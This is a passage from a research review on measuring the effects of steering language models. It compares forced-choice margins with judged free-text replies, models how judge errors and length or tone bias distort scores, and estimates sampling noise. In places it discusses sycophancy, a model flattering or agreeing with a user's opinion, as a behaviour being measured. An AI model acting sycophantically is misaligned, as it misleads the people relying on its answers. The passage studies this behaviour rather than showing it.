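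It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond grammar. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which examines how models handle implied meanings, found that the two methods often disagreed and that neither was consistently better. Tests of values have no answer key to show which method is better, so if a model's continuations favour loyalty and its answers favour fairness, a researcher can't simply call one of them its real judgment.

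### Errors in scoring text

Free text needs a judge to score it, usually another language model, and the judge can be wrong. In an unusually careful check, Gao and colleagues had two people score 180 replies without knowing which were steered, and an author settled the largest disagreements. The judges' scores correlated at 0.93 with the final human scores, about as well as the two people agreed with each other. But a steering study depends on differences between scores, which are harder to get right. The judges and the people agreed on whether scores rose or fell in 10 of 12 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction. Raj's judge had no human check. An author who reviewed 30 of Jaipersaud and Creager's mailbox runs agreed with the judge on 25.

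A judge's errors can hide a change or create one. Suppose a judge labels replies as caring or not. It recognises a share t of the caring replies and wrongly accepts a share f of the others. If the true share of caring replies is r, then

measured share = f + (t − f) · r

With t at 0.9 and f at 0.1, a true rise of 10 points is measured as 8. This error is mild because t and f are the same before and after steering. The error is more serious if steering changes them. Suppose the true share r stays at 30%, but longer, warmer replies raise f from 0.10 to 0.20. The measured share then rises by 7 points, although the model gives caring answers no more often than before.

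Assuming a fixed level of leniency can't rule this out, because the gap between Hao and colleagues' two judges varied with the model being scored. In one group of dilemmas, Qwen3-Max scored DeepSeek-R1 3.5 points higher than GLM-4.6 did on a 100-point scale, but the difference for Doubao was only 1.2 points. The judges ranked the eight models similarly, so the benchmark can still separate strong models from weak ones. But a study that reported a 2-point gain after steering would need to show that the gain appeared with both judges.

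Length and tone are the most likely sources of such errors. In Zhou and Ackerman's comparison of ordinary and high-effort prompts, the judges tended to prefer longer entries in three of the four tasks, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.26, though the longer entries may well have been better. In a moral test, however, a steered model might write three sympathetic paragraphs and then recommend the same act as before. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* separated tone from content in its sycophancy tests and found that the advantage of weight steering was especially clear for content. A judge that scored only how agreeable the replies sounded could have missed that advantage. Scoring the verdict separately therefore helps, for instance by having the judge extract the recommended act before it rates anything else.

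Sampling adds noise even if the judge classifies every reply correctly. The same noise arises when a researcher can't see the margin directly and estimates it from repeated replies. On a single evenly balanced item, detecting a shift of 0.2 nats at twice the standard error would take about 800 replies before the intervention and 800 after.

### Interpreting agreement and disagreement

Each pattern of results suggests different explanations and a different next step:

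| Result | Likely explanations | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The margin moves, but written answers to the same prompt don't | The items started far from even odds, or the model begins its replies with something other than an answer | Starting margins and answer mass |
| Forced answers move, but open replies don't | The effect depends on the format, or the open prompts left no room for change | Open prompts on which the unsteered model gives mixed answers |
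| Open replies move, but forced answers don't | The judge is scoring tone, or the effect builds up over a long reply | A separate score for the recommended act |
| Replies move, but actions don't | The model changed what it professes, or it never reached the decision | The share of runs that end without a decision |
| Margins, replies and actions all move together | The intervention had a broad effect, which may still be on a neighbouring value | The same tests for the other foundations |

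When forced-choice and free-text scores move in opposite directions, as they did for sycophancy in Gao and colleagues' study, the result needs more caution than a null result. The two tests may measure different things under one name. A vector can plausibly increase agreement with a user's opinion on A-or-B questions without increasing flattery in replies, or the reverse.

Some apparent disagreements arise only because free text is measured less precisely than the forced-choice margin. A researcher can use the margin to predict how much the text should change. If an item's margin rises from 0.5 to 1.0 nats, the share of "wrong" answers should rise from 62% to 73%. With 50 written replies before and 50 after, the standard error of that difference is about 9 points, so finding no change would not be surprising. With 500 of each, the standard error is about 3 points, and finding no change would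 mean that the prediction from the margin was wrong.
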